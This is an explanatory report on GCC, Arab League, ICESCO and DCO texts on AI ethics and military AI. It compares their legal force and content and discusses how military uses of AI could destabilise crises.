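# Gulf and international agreements on AI values, AI safety and limits on military AI

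## What counts as an accord, and which military uses of AI are called destabilising

Governments have agreed a growing number of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern values, meaning the moral and cultural principles that AI systems should respect. Others concern safety, meaning the precautions that makers and users should take against accidents and misuse. A third group concerns armed forces, particularly uses of AI that could start a war nobody intended or widen an existing one. No known accord, in the Gulf or worldwide, covers all three. The texts have different members and very different legal force, so anyone who wants to know what a given state has promised has to check each one.

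Here, "accord" means any text that several states have agreed to, whether or not it is legally binding. Limiting the term to treaties would leave out most of what states have so far agreed about AI.

The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) are a good starting point because they have their own ethics manual for AI, take part in Arab, Islamic and UN processes, and came under missile and drone attack from Iran in 2026.

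### How the GCC decides

Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) founded the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) in Abu Dhabi on 25 May 1981, two years after the Iranian revolution and in the first year of the Iran-Iraq war. The *Charter of the Co-operation Council for the Arab States of the Gulf* (1981) commits the members, in Article 4, to coordination "in all fields" and lists areas in which they should write similar regulations, including commerce, communications, education, health and legislation. Defence is not on that list. The members built their military cooperation through later agreements, above all a joint defence agreement of 2000, and at their Manama summit in December 2025 the GCC's leaders repeated that an attack on one is an attack on all. A Gulf text on AI ethics therefore fits easily under the 1981 charter, while a rule on military AI would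 more naturally come from the Joint Defence Council, where the defence ministers sit.

The Supreme Council, the highest body, consists of the six heads of state and holds one regular session a year. The Ministerial Council, normally the foreign ministers, meets every three months and prepares the summit's business. Specialised committees of ministers, for example those for justice or finance, develop proposals in their own fields, and the General Secretariat writes studies, prepares drafts and follows up decisions. Oumloud, in *Towards Unifying the Regulations (Laws)*, an Arabic study of Gulf lawmaking, points out that the Charter does not provide for a Gulf parliament. A common law can therefore pass from a committee of ministers to the heads of state without a vote in any elected Gulf assembly.

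Four of the six states make a quorum. Procedural questions need a majority, but a decision of substance needs the agreement of every state that takes part in the vote, so any one government can block a text. A reluctant government can instead abstain, which lets the text pass and, under the Supreme Council's rules of procedure, puts on record that the decision does not bind that state.

Enforcement is even weaker. If members disagree over the Charter, the Supreme Council may set up a commission for that one dispute, which sends its opinion back to the Council. The Middle East Institute (2026) describes a mixed record in *The Gulf Cooperation Council*: the members have a working customs union and a joint military force, but their plan for a single currency stalled after Oman left it in 2006 and the UAE in 2009. In 2017 three members cut ties with a fourth, Qatar, and the rift lasted until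 a summit agreement in January 2021.

### Guiding texts and unified laws

The Supreme Council can adopt a common text as a guide or as binding law. A reader who mistakes a guide for binding law will overestimate what the Gulf states have agreed to.

Guiding texts are usually called "reference laws". The one closest to AI regulation is the Riyadh Document on information-technology crimes, which has 39 articles. According to *The Process and Achievements* (GCC, 2014), the Supreme Council approved it in December 2010 as a reference law for four years, with automatic renewal unless member states had comments. National drafters may borrow from reference laws, as some did from an earlier one on family law, but governments are not obliged to follow them.

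A binding unified law works differently, although it too goes through national procedure. The Supreme Council adopted a common law against dumping, the sale of imports at unfairly low prices, in December 2003. The Saudi Council of Ministers then considered it on the basis that it was "a mandatory law", and Bahrain approved an amended version through Law No. (48) of 2011. The national step can take years. Oman used Royal Decree No. 27/2026 to apply a unified industrial law that the Supreme Council had adopted in December 2022. Other texts set their own deadline. A GCC act on fertilisers becomes mandatory six months after the Supreme Council approves it, according to FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's food agency.

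A text's title does not reliably show which type it is. The GCC's text on people with disabilities is titled a "unified guiding law" in Arabic, so the word "unified" does not identify the type. A text's status is also not always permanent. The common customs law began in November 1999 as a reference law for one year, and the UAE government's published version records that members' comments were to be used in revising it. A guiding text on AI could in principle change status in the same way, but only through a new decision by the Supreme Council.

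### The ladder of commitment

Outside the Gulf, too, states can commit themselves more or less firmly. An ethics manual is the weakest commitment. A government joins when its ministers or officials approve the text, usually without signing or ratifying anything. It faces no legal consequence if it later buys or builds systems that violate the manual. Other members can raise the matter at the next meeting, and the manual may still shape national laws and purchasing rules, which are legally binding within the country.

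A political declaration is a public promise by a state. A minister signs it at a summit, or the government notifies the organisers of its endorsement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that sixty countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. A state that breaks such a promise faces criticism and some loss of trust, but no court can hear a case based on the declaration alone. States also choose whether to join, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in a submission to the UN that the existing declaration and summits on military AI are not universal.

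Whether a document is a treaty or a declaration depends in law on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on what they called the document. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is working on this distinction. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee in June 2026. According to the legal research centre ICLRC, the work aims to help states tell binding and non-binding agreements apart, not to make non-binding ones binding. The Commission has also taken up the question of whether a non-binding text can still have legal effects.

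A UN General Assembly resolution addresses more states than a declaration but is no more binding. States adopt it by vote or consensus, and it becomes a recommendation to every UN member, including those that voted against it. A government that disregards it faces no penalty, but the resolution can initiate reports, expert panels and negotiations. Security Council resolutions, by contrast, can be binding and can authorise force. In November 1990, the Council authorised the use of "all necessary means" to reverse Iraq's occupation of Kuwait.

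Only a treaty is designed to create legal duties. A state normally joins by signing and then ratifying, or by acceding later, as its own constitution requires. EGIC's *International Law and the GCC* explains that in the UAE, the rulers of the emirates ratify treaties by decree in the Federal Supreme Council, and a treaty becomes domestic law without a binding vote of the legislature. Breaching a treaty is a wrong under international law. The other parties can demand that the breach stop, claim reparation and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend their own obligations. A court can hear the dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction.

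Even when states agree a treaty, some may not carry it out. In 2016 the GCC states agreed a common framework for value-added tax at 5%. Bahrain ratified the agreement in 2018, as the register of its Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission shows. But according to the Middle East Institute, only four of the six states have introduced the tax, at rates from 5% to 15%. Military uses of software are harder to observe from outside than a tax.

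### What makes a military use destabilising

The word "destabilising" comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2025) gives the usual definition of strategic stability, a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first. Horowitz extends the idea beyond nuclear weapons. Under stable conditions, war can still happen, but only if someone deliberately chooses it. A destabilising use of AI is then one that makes war more likely to start by mistake, to start with a first strike, or to escalate faster than leaders can manage. Such a use may be lawful and may never harm a civilian. Analysts describe three main ways AI could have these effects.

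Speed gets the most attention. Software can propose a target or a response within seconds, and a commander who spends minutes checking the proposal may lose the engagement, so commanders check less. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries trusted their system's mistaken identification of aircraft and fired on their own side. Horowitz cites the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Training helps, though SIPRI warns that even people who fully understand a system may lack the time to assess its output. The danger is greatest where nuclear forces stand ready to launch on warning of an attack, as those of Russia and the United States do. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so a launch would take longer. Some American writers have used the word "hyperwar"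 for fighting that is too fast for any human control. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, linked this prospect to the loss of any means of managing escalation.

The danger of misread signals predates AI. In 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. An AI system for the same job would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, because there is no data from real ones, and an adversary might feed it false data. Operators who trusted it more than Petrov trusted his system would be less likely to question a false alarm. A victim can also misread the purpose of a real attack. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker means to blind the conventional forces,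 but the victim concludes that someone is disabling its nuclear deterrent.

AI can destabilise a crisis without any error if it makes a state fear losing its nuclear forces. A nuclear deterrent depends on enough weapons surviving an attack to strike back, which is why states hide missiles on mobile launchers and in submarines. If an opponent's drones, sensors and pattern-recognition software seem able to find those missiles, their owner has a reason to fire them in a crisis before they are destroyed. Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar partly illustrates this danger. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine now includes the use of uncrewed aircraft among the aerial attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

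The evidence for these risks is thin because, as Horowitz acknowledges, AI has entered nuclear forces too recently for anyone to measure its effect. There are also decent arguments against them. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. Armed forces want weapons that work and commanders want to keep control of them, so both have reasons to be careful. Even if AI helps find a mobile launcher, the launcher will have moved by the time a missile arrives, and tracking submarines across an ocean would take advances in batteries and sensors as well as in AI. SIPRI agrees that large, varied arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller ones, such as those of Pakistan or North Korea, may not. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their ability to strike back to take the biggest risks with automation, which suggests that the danger starts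 with the weaker nuclear powers.

No GCC state has nuclear weapons, but the same logic applies to aircraft on a runway or to an air-defence battery with a few minutes' warning. SIPRI observes that short flight times between India and Pakistan leave less time to decide. Flight times across the Gulf are also short because it is narrow.

### Three kinds of military AI

Accords on military AI differ in what they regulate. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States discuss such weapons mainly at the UN in Geneva, where the central demand is that a human keep control over the use of force.

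A decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend a course of action, but a person formally decides whether to attack. Voluntary declarations on responsible military AI cover these systems, while a ban on autonomous weapons would not, however closely an officer follows the system's recommendations. This gap matters because, in SIPRI's analysis, the main risk is less that AI will remove people from the process than that it will weaken the conditions they need for their judgement to count. For example, an officer who approves a list of targets that nobody has time to read still satisfies the letter of most rules about human control.

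AI in nuclear command covers early warning, targeting and the decision to launch. Commitments in this area are narrow and come from very few states. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the presidents of the United States and China jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. Some systems are both autonomous weapons and nuclear ones, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously.

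These distinctions let governments sound more restrictive than they are. China has called for international rules on military AI that would eventually be binding, but its position paper doesn't mention restricting lethal autonomous weapons, as The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reported in 2026. Software that helps a navy find an opponent's missile submarines is one of the most worrying uses of AI, yet it falls outside all three sets of rules. It doesn't fire or launch anything and can leave every decision to a human, but it could still give the opponent a reason to shoot first.

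## The GCC's ethics manual and its plan for a common AI strategy

The main Gulf text on AI values is the *Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use*, which the ministers in charge of digital government issued for the six GCC states. Like other guiding texts, it is not binding. The ministers' committee also oversees work on a common AI strategy. A separate body that advises the heads of state has studied unified AI legislation.

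### How the manual came about

In June 2021 the Ministerial Committee for Digital Government (the e-government committee) approved a proposal from the General Secretariat for a team on AI and emerging technologies. In an October 2025 speech in Abu Dhabi, Jasem Albudaiwi, the GCC's Secretary General, said the team supports research, helps improve government services and works towards a "flexible regulatory and legislative environment" (GCC General Secretariat, 2025). He put the ethics manual first among the team's results.

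The manual began as a Bahraini initiative. The ministers discussed a guideline on AI ethics at their seventh meeting, in Muscat, according to an undated Oman Observer report, *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics*. They also discussed a joint electronic portal during the same visit.

Accounts of the manual's adoption give different years, but 2023 is the best supported. The chair of the committee's tenth meeting, in October 2026, gave that year in his opening speech, as the Bahraini daily Akhbar Al Khaleej (2026) reported. The numbering of the meetings also fits, since the ninth was still in preparation in spring 2025 and the tenth took place in autumn 2026, so at roughly one meeting a year the seventh falls in 2023. The later dates refer to later steps. A committee of senior officials endorsed "Bahrain's AI Ethics Guideline" in 2025, and Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps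 for a joint action on economic reforms* includes the manual in an undated list of joint measures, next to a framework for the privacy of personal data. Some doubt remains because the report from Muscat describes the ministers as reviewing the guideline, and they may have formally approved it later.

On 27 July 2025, Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) announced that it had adopted the GCC manual and launched a national policy on the use of AI. According to iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), the policy is for officials who develop and run digital services, decision-makers and legislators. It calls for compliance with the country's data protection law, its law on state documents, its open data policy and the GCC manual. This gives Bahraini officials a stronger reason to follow the manual than the GCC text alone does, although a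 policy is weaker than a statute.

### What the manual asks of a government office

Bahrain's official summary names three values that AI should respect: human dignity, Islamic principles and the national identity of the GCC states. It also mentions regional cooperation, environmental protection and human well-being. The core principles are human autonomy, safety and reliability, justice and non-discrimination, and protection of privacy and data. The summary doesn't set out procedures or thresholds, so what each principle means in practice depends on the office that applies it.

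A hypothetical ministry pays emergency support to families. It receives 1,000 claims a month, and its caseworkers can examine 200 in the first week. The ministry buys a system that ranks the claims by predicted need, based on caseworkers' past decisions.

The principle of human autonomy would require that a caseworker can move a claim up the list and has time to do so. A caseworker who confirms 200 rankings in an afternoon has formal control but uses hardly any judgement. The principle also gives the office a reason to let claimants speak to a person.

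To meet the safety and reliability requirement, the ministry should test the system on past claims with known outcomes before using its rankings for real families. It should repeat the test whenever the eligibility rules change, because a system trained on the old rules will keep applying them. The ministry also needs a way to process claims when the system is down.

Justice and non-discrimination are harder to check. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 claims are truly urgent. Of these, 240 come from families with complete records and 60 from families with thin ones, such as widows whose household papers are in a relative's name. The system places 180 claims from the first group and 20 from the second in the top 200. Every claim in the top 200 is urgent, so a manager who inspects only those claims will find no mistakes. Yet an urgent claim had a 75% chance of quick attention if the family's records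 were complete, and a 33% chance if they were thin. To discover this, the office has to review the claims the system ranked low, which takes the staff time it bought the system to save. The office could then reserve some of the 200 places for families with thin records, but some urgent claims from other families would wait longer, and the principle of justice doesn't specify how many places to reserve.

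Under the privacy principle, the ministry would have to justify each kind of data it gives the system. Medical records or electricity bills might improve the ranking, but families may not expect a benefits office to have them. In Bahrain, this principle has the clearest legal backing because the country's data protection law applies regardless of the manual's status.

Of the three values, dignity is the easiest to apply here. A family whose claim has to wait should get a reason it can understand, rather than a numerical score. Islamic principles probably matter less for ranking claims than for, say, a government chatbot that answers questions about marriage or inheritance. Muslim scholars disagree on many such questions, and the summary doesn't name anyone who would decide whether a system's answer is acceptable.

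National identity could mean that a system should understand Gulf Arabic and local names. But in the several GCC states where foreigners outnumber citizens, a value based on national identity could conflict with non-discrimination. If the law reserves a benefit for citizens, a system that rejects foreign applicants is applying the law. A hospital system that moved foreign patients down a waiting list would be much harder to defend, and an office would want guidance on how to tell such cases apart.

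None of the official accounts of the manual mentions military use, which is unsurprising because the ministers who issued it run government websites, data exchange and digital services. Reliability and human autonomy would also be sensible requirements for targeting software, but a guide from a digital government committee does not oblige an air force to apply them.

### The prosecutors' document

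A second Gulf text on AI ethics, the *Document on the Ethics of AI in the Work of Public Prosecution* (GCC, 2023), is more precise and applies to only one profession. A committee of deputy attorneys general recommended it on 25 September 2023, and the six states' attorneys general and public prosecutors adopted it in Muscat on 16 October. The Qatar News Agency's *GCC Attorneys General, Public Prosecutors Approve Ethics Document for AI* (2023) announced the approval a day later. The document has nine articles, one for definitions and one for each of eight principles: fairness, oversight, transparency, explainability, security, human values, sustainability and privacy.

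Because the document is written for prosecution staff, it can give them specific tasks. For example, a prosecutor might use software to help handle the file of a driver accused of a minor offence, then issue a penal order, which imposes a penalty without a full trial. Under Article 4, the prosecution must tell the driver that AI helped with the decision, and the driver may ask for an explanation. Under Article 5, the explanation should describe the data and algorithms in non-technical language as far as possible. Article 3 calls for a procedure through which the driver can challenge the decision and for a named person to be responsible at each stage. It also forbids staff to blame the software for a wrong decision. Under Article 2, the driver has a right to a fair decision by a member of the prosecution and need not accept one made by the software.

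Developers and operators should also carry out reasonable tests for bias in the data, and operators should quickly shut down any system found to produce it. Developers have to keep documents that show how the algorithm works. Operators need a tested backup plan and defences against attack, and should measure the environmental effect of their data centres' energy use. Under Article 9, they should not use surveillance technology in ways that violate Gulf or international standards on privacy and the rights of the parties.

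The same rights to be told, to get an explanation and to appeal would help benefits claimants a good deal, but Bahrain's summary of the general manual doesn't list any of them.

The prosecutors' text still has large gaps. Its warning against biased data lists belief, sex and colour as forbidden grounds but omits nationality, which matters in countries where so many of the people who come before prosecutors are foreigners. It doesn't rule out any particular use of AI, so a prosecution service could buy software that predicts whether a suspect will offend again. It also doesn't set up a body to hear complaints or require the states to report on what they have done. Many of the articles are worded as obligations, but the preface describes the document as non-binding guidance. A prosecutor who never tells a defendant about the software therefore breaks a professional commitment, but doesn't break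 the law unless national law requires disclosure.

The Gulf attorneys general returned to the subject three years later, in October 2026, when they adopted a Bahraini draft on "rules" for using AI in prosecution work, Akhbar Al Khaleej reported. The titles of GCC texts do not reliably indicate their legal force, so these "rules" may be no more binding than a text on ethics.

### Soft regulation and the case for it

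The GCC's reliance on guidance matches what its member governments do at home. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, examined the six countries' national AI strategies and related policies from 2018 to 2024. They found that the governments practise "soft regulation", depending on strategies and ethical principles instead of binding rules. They accept that this helps new technology spread quickly, but they worry that nobody can enforce the principles, and that governments or companies may use them for "ethicswashing", which means advertising high standards without changing how they behave.

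In the benefits office example, the ministry could easily quote the manual in its tender documents, train its staff in AI ethics and publish a statement on fairness without ever looking at the claims at the bottom of the ranking. Its managers might sincerely believe that a list with no visible errors was fair.

*AI Governance in the GCC States* is a study of documents, so it can't establish how common such behaviour is. Strategies and policies record what governments intend, and checking whether an office follows its principles would take audits, complaint records or interviews with people affected by its systems. The study does show that the six governments have left themselves few ways to detect or correct an office's failures. It also raises the question of how well the Gulf approach fits with foreign rules, above all the European Union's AI Act, which imposes legal duties and allows fines.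 A Gulf company that sells an AI system in Europe has to meet those duties, even if it faces only principles at home.

The Gulf governments have a reasonable case for flexibility. Albudaiwi told the AI legislation forum in Abu Dhabi that laws should be renewable and should balance innovation against the protection of rights and values. He said member states had already invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and planned to invest hundreds of billions by 2030. A badly designed law could drive some of that money elsewhere. The GCC's own procedure is another reason for flexibility, though he didn't mention it. A unified law can take years, during which AI systems change a great deal, but a committee of ministers can revise a manual at its next meeting.

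However, he also said that "prudent legislation is not an obstacle to progress". He is the GCC's most senior official, and he acknowledged that "the absence of unified legislative standards" was one of the main remaining problems, along with data protection and the use of AI for harmful purposes or cyberattacks.

The speed at which AI changes is a convincing argument against writing technical rules into binding law. A law that prescribed a particular test for bias might be out of date before all six states had applied it. The argument is much less convincing for the rights in the prosecutors' document, because people will have the same reasons to want to know that software helped decide their case, and to appeal to a human, however much the software changes in the next ten years. Governments could make those few rights binding and leave the technical detail to guidance that officials can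 update.

### A common strategy and a unified law

The GCC has pursued a common strategy and a unified law separately. The proposal for a strategy came from the digital government officials. Bahrain presented it to the AI team in spring 2025, and the executive committee for digital government, which prepares the ministers' meetings, approved it in Kuwait soon afterwards. Kuwait Times' *Kuwait committed to enhancing GCC digital integration* notes that the meeting coincided with the GCC's 44th anniversary, which puts it in late May. The committee planned workshops with sectors that had already used AI successfully, including makers of AI-driven games. It chose Bahrain to lead the work, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*, and sent the ministers two further proposals, one for AI in public services and one for AI in climate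 forecasting and disaster management. By October 2025 Albudaiwi was listing general frameworks on both subjects among the AI team's achievements. The strategy was still in preparation, and he called it a "unified Gulf guiding strategy", so it too would be non-binding.

Even in Bahrain, ministries disagreed about whether the Gulf needed a common AI strategy. Three members of parliament had asked the government to work with the other GCC states on one. The Daily Tribune's *GCC AI Strategy Proposal Heads to Parliament* reports that the transport and telecommunications ministry answered that Arab communications ministers had already adopted an Arab AI strategy in January 2025, and that a second document could duplicate it. The ministry suggested a working group under the General Secretariat to help the Gulf states carry out the Arab strategy. The interior ministry, which includes iGA, wanted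 a separate Gulf strategy with shared policies and standards. Several other ministries said the matter was outside their remit. The parliamentary committee that reviewed the proposal recommended it.

The transport ministry's objection is a good one if the Gulf strategy mostly repeats general aims about skills, investment and ethics. A Gulf text would be more useful on matters that the six states share with each other but not with the wider Arab world, such as their common market and the network that links their government systems. It could, for example, set common standards for buying AI systems. If all six governments required the same bias test, a supplier would need to run it only once, and a small state such as Bahrain would have more weight in negotiations with large foreign companies.

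The unified law started at a higher level, with the heads of state. At their summit in Kuwait on 1 December 2024, they asked the Consultative Commission, which advises the Supreme Council, to prepare unified Gulf policies and legislation for the use of AI. At the Manama summit on 3 December 2025, they "reviewed" the Commission's views on the subject, according to the communiqué from the GCC General Secretariat (2025). The communiqué records no approval or timetable for AI, whereas the leaders "approved" unified rules for the owners of jointly owned property, a Gulf civil aviation authority and a strategy against money laundering for 2026 to 2030. They dealt with AI in one item, together with natural disasters and obstacles to the integration of services.

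Bahrain held the GCC presidency in 2026 and chaired most of the relevant committees. The executive committee for digital government met online in May. According to iGA's *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting of the GCC Digital Government* (2026), the committee discussed a government services award, the results of a workshop on UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation and preparations for the ministers' next meeting. iGA's account doesn't mention the common strategy.

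In October the Gulf's telecommunications ministers considered a Saudi proposal that the GCC states build a shared digital network and pool their computing power, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026) reported. Saudi data centre capacity had grown from 68 megawatts in 2021 to more than 467 in 2026, with over $14.9 billion of investment. If the six states pooled their computing power, they would soon need shared laws, because an ethics manual can't settle which country's rules and courts apply. A Kuwaiti hospital that ran an AI model in a Saudi data centre, for example, would want to know which country's privacy rules protected its patients and which court would hear a complaint.

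The digital government ministers held their tenth meeting in Bahrain on 29 October 2026. Bahrain's chief of police, Lieutenant General Tariq Al Hassan, chaired it on behalf of the interior minister. He told the ministers that Iran's attacks on data centres and internet lines had shown that digital infrastructure was part of the security system. He called AI both an opportunity and a challenge for governments, and said its use needed frameworks and ethics. He also welcomed the approval of Bahrain's ethics manual and of a "Gulf guiding strategy".

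Since he was talking about AI, he most likely meant the common AI strategy, which Albudaiwi had described in nearly the same words a year before. If so, the GCC approved the strategy about seventeen months after commissioning it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the GCC also has a guiding strategy for e-government, which runs from 2024 to 2030. Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026), which gives the Qatari account of the meeting, mentions joint projects, better services and "modern technologies" but reports no decision on AI.

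The legislative standards that Albudaiwi found missing would still need a decision by the heads of state, even if the strategy were approved. Their next annual summit is due in late 2026.

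## Arab, Islamic and Gulf-led charters on AI ethics

Bahrain's transport ministry advised against a separate Gulf strategy on AI because the Arab states already had one. In July 2025 the Arab League's working group on AI added an ethics code, the *Arab Charter on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has 40 principles in 59 pages. Other League and Islamic bodies have also written charters, as has an intergovernmental organisation based in Riyadh. None of these texts is a treaty. They differ mainly in who backs them and how much of their content is specific to the region.

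### The Arab Charter

The Arab Charter started as a proposal from Palestine, whose communications ministry wrote a first draft and revised it with the Arab Information and Communication Technologies Organization (AICTO), a specialised body of the Arab League. In April 2024 a League coordination committee, chaired by Secretary-General Ahmed Aboul Gheit, discussed "unethical uses" of AI and asked AICTO to prepare a charter. The League's Economic and Social Council approved the committee's decisions that September. The final version incorporates comments from Arab governments, League agencies and the working group.

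Aboul Gheit argues in his foreword that Arab countries should help shape AI and not merely try to catch up with it. The published text traces the charter's mandate in detail but contains no record of a vote by the member states on the final wording. It is fair to call the charter a League document, but it doesn't show whether any particular government has formally accepted it.

The drafters describe their work as voluntary guidance that does not replace national policy or law, and they invite governments, companies and universities to endorse it. But they also want states to set mandatory standards for assessing the ethical impact of technical projects before launch, and regulators to turn the principles into rules with penalties. These measures would bind people only in states that enacted them.

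The Arab Charter proposes five follow-up mechanisms: public education and training, the inclusion of its principles in national strategies, a permanent body for Arab coordination, separate charters for important sectors, and periodic revision, which the working group might handle. The coordination work would include regular regional progress reports, the closest the scheme comes to monitoring. The proposals have no deadlines, and a government that ignored the charter would at worst receive an unfavorable report.

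The charter hardly mentions weapons. The drafters' list of risks includes extremist groups that might use AI to develop smart weapons, but not weapons that member states' own forces might buy. Still, the charter applies to government institutions without exempting armed forces, and security is among the sectors that should get their own charters, so a defence ministry could choose to apply the text.

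The annex's clause on machines that steer and control themselves would then matter a good deal. It requires the operator to keep the final decision and bear the responsibility, and the machine to be easy to stop, disable or override safely. Applied to an armed drone, this would come close to the human control that many states demand in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and an air-defence battery in automatic mode might not meet the requirement. The drafters were probably thinking of civilian machines, since they list aircraft alongside self-driving cars and smart homes as examples of AI systems.

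### ALECSO's charter for schools, culture and research

The Arab League Educational, Cultural and Scientific Organization (ALECSO) published a charter for its own sector in Tunis in June 2025, a month before the League's general charter. A committee of three, two of them academics from Tunisia and Egypt, drafted it. According to ALECSO (2025), experts from 16 member states took part, including every GCC state except Kuwait. The Arab Charter recommends the ALECSO charter as a model for other sectors.

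ALECSO's text has 16 principles, each with guidelines for education, culture and scientific research, which makes it more specific than most ethics codes. Under its guidelines, AI alone should not decide a person's educational or professional path, and a teacher should remain part of any "personalised" learning system. Researchers should disclose how they used AI, and should not use generative AI at all when writing dissertations or articles for refereed journals. That last rule was already strict in 2025, and it must be hard to follow now that so much scientific work involves these tools.

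The fifth principle requires respect for Arab cultural heritage and for Islamic beliefs and values. Developers and users must not distort or offend them, and AI should not expose young students to material that conflicts with them. Under the research guidelines, studies should not offend or distort Arab culture. But the guidelines for the first principle promote freedom of scientific research. The charter has no procedure for resolving conflicts between these guidelines, which could arise if a historian used AI to compare early religious manuscripts and reached a conclusion that many believers found offensive.

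ALECSO encourages governments to change their laws to implement the charter and to take legal measures against violations. It also wants national monitoring and compliance indicators, which member states would have to set up themselves, as with the Arab Charter. Military uses fall outside ALECSO's field.

### Two texts named after Riyadh

The *Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World* dates from 2024. The Arab Charter lists it as a source and credits it to ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, working with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency. The Riyadh Charter's stated aims are to protect individuals' basic rights and to strengthen international cooperation on AI in line with both Islamic and universal values. ICESCO's sponsorship doesn't establish that every member state endorsed the text, so it would be a mistake to count them all as parties.

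The *Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration* is older and has little to do with religion. Ministers issued it through the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, at the Global AI Summit in September 2022. Its seven pillars are the digital divide, underprivileged communities, digital development, fairness, innovation, climate change and international cooperation. Most are aims for economic and social development, and only fairness is mainly about how an AI system should treat people.

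DCO later covered much of what the declaration lacked in its *DCO Principles for Ethical AI*, which address accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy, the environment, social benefit and human oversight. Comparing the two texts, DCO (2025) acknowledged that the declaration only partly implied protection of privacy and left accountability implicit. All 16 member states endorsed the Principles in 2025, according to the Egyptian Gazette's *DCO unveils groundbreaking AI Ethics Evaluator at global summit in Geneva* (2025), and DCO's *Ethical AI* describes the adoption as unanimous. State support is therefore better documented for the Principles than for the Arab Charter. The commitment is light, however, since DCO presents the Principles as a "constructive roadmap" that is not meant to be restrictive.

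The seventh principle, on human autonomy and oversight, explicitly lists military applications alongside healthcare and the courts as areas where AI may influence life-and-death decisions and where human judgement must remain central. People must always be able to override an AI system and shut it down. DCO also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too readily, so the principle covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that choose them. But it would not stop a state from using AI to track another country's missile launchers.

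### From a principle to a hospital contract

In July 2026 DCO launched a guidebook to help officials turn the Principles into policy. It presented the guidebook with SDAIA and a Saudi-based research centre in Geneva, alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to DCO (2026), the guidebook links each principle to types of risk, sets out "soft, medium, and hard" policy options, and offers templates for a national AI law, for public purchasing and for human rights impact assessments. DCO also has an online tool, the AI Ethics Evaluator, for assessing individual systems.

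Suppose a health ministry wants its hospitals to use software that reads chest scans and marks the urgent ones. It starts from the principle of human oversight. Officials would first identify the risk, which here is that doctors will gradually stop disagreeing with the software.

They would then judge how serious that risk is. According to DCO, a developer or user of the system answers the Evaluator's questions about the severity and likelihood of possible harms in six categories, and the tool returns a chart of the main risks with recommendations. Missing a collapsed lung is a severe harm, but its likelihood is harder to estimate, because a doctor who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be checking every scan or none of them. The tool's result depends on honest and well-informed answers from people who may already want to buy the system.

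The next step is to choose a policy. A soft option might be written advice that doctors should look at each scan before they see the software's rating. A medium one might make proper oversight a condition of public contracts, and a hard one might require it by law, with penalties. The guidebook also covers how the choice should vary with a country's maturity in AI governance. This is sensible because enforcing a law requires inspectors who understand the systems they inspect.

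If the ministry chose the contract, it could adapt the purchasing template to require a test of whether doctors catch the software's mistakes, because "Doctors must supervise the system" would be too vague to enforce. The hospital would add 50 scans to an ordinary month's work, all of which the software is known to misread, and a second doctor would check them so that no patient is put at risk. Doctors who catch 45 of the mistakes are supervising the software, while those who catch 10 are mostly approving its output. The Principles call for clear thresholds for human intervention but don't supply any, so the ministry would have to decide how many mistakes a doctor may miss.

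The same test would suit officers who approve targets proposed by software. DCO gives examples for the guidebook from healthcare, public services and education, but none from the military. Defence ministries therefore get much less practical help in applying the principle that refers to armed forces than health ministries get.

At the launch, DCO's Secretary-General, Deemah AlYahya, argued that the world has enough principles but lacks "the capacity to act on them", in a statement published by DCO (2026). This describes many poorer states well, and a ready-made contract or draft law could save a small ministry there months of work. It fits the richer Gulf states less well, because they can afford lawyers and auditors. The main weakness that Albous and colleagues found in their policies was a preference for principles that nobody enforces, and a template won't help a government that would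 rather not have a binding rule.

Qatar added another initiative in the same month, when it launched a Global Alliance for AI Ethics.

### How regional are the values?

Officials often present such charters as expressing the region's own values. The Arab Charter's drafters say its emphasis on Arab culture, values and society sets it apart from other codes. Sorting its 40 principles by subject is one way to check this claim.

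| Subject | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, language, family and cultural identity | 6 | Support for Arabic and its dialects; protection of family values |
| Arab priorities and self-reliance | 4 | Technological independence; laws suited to local conditions |
| Cooperation among Arab states | 7 | Shared infrastructure; common positions in international talks |
| Matters found in most ethics codes | 23 | Privacy, transparency, human oversight, environmental protection |

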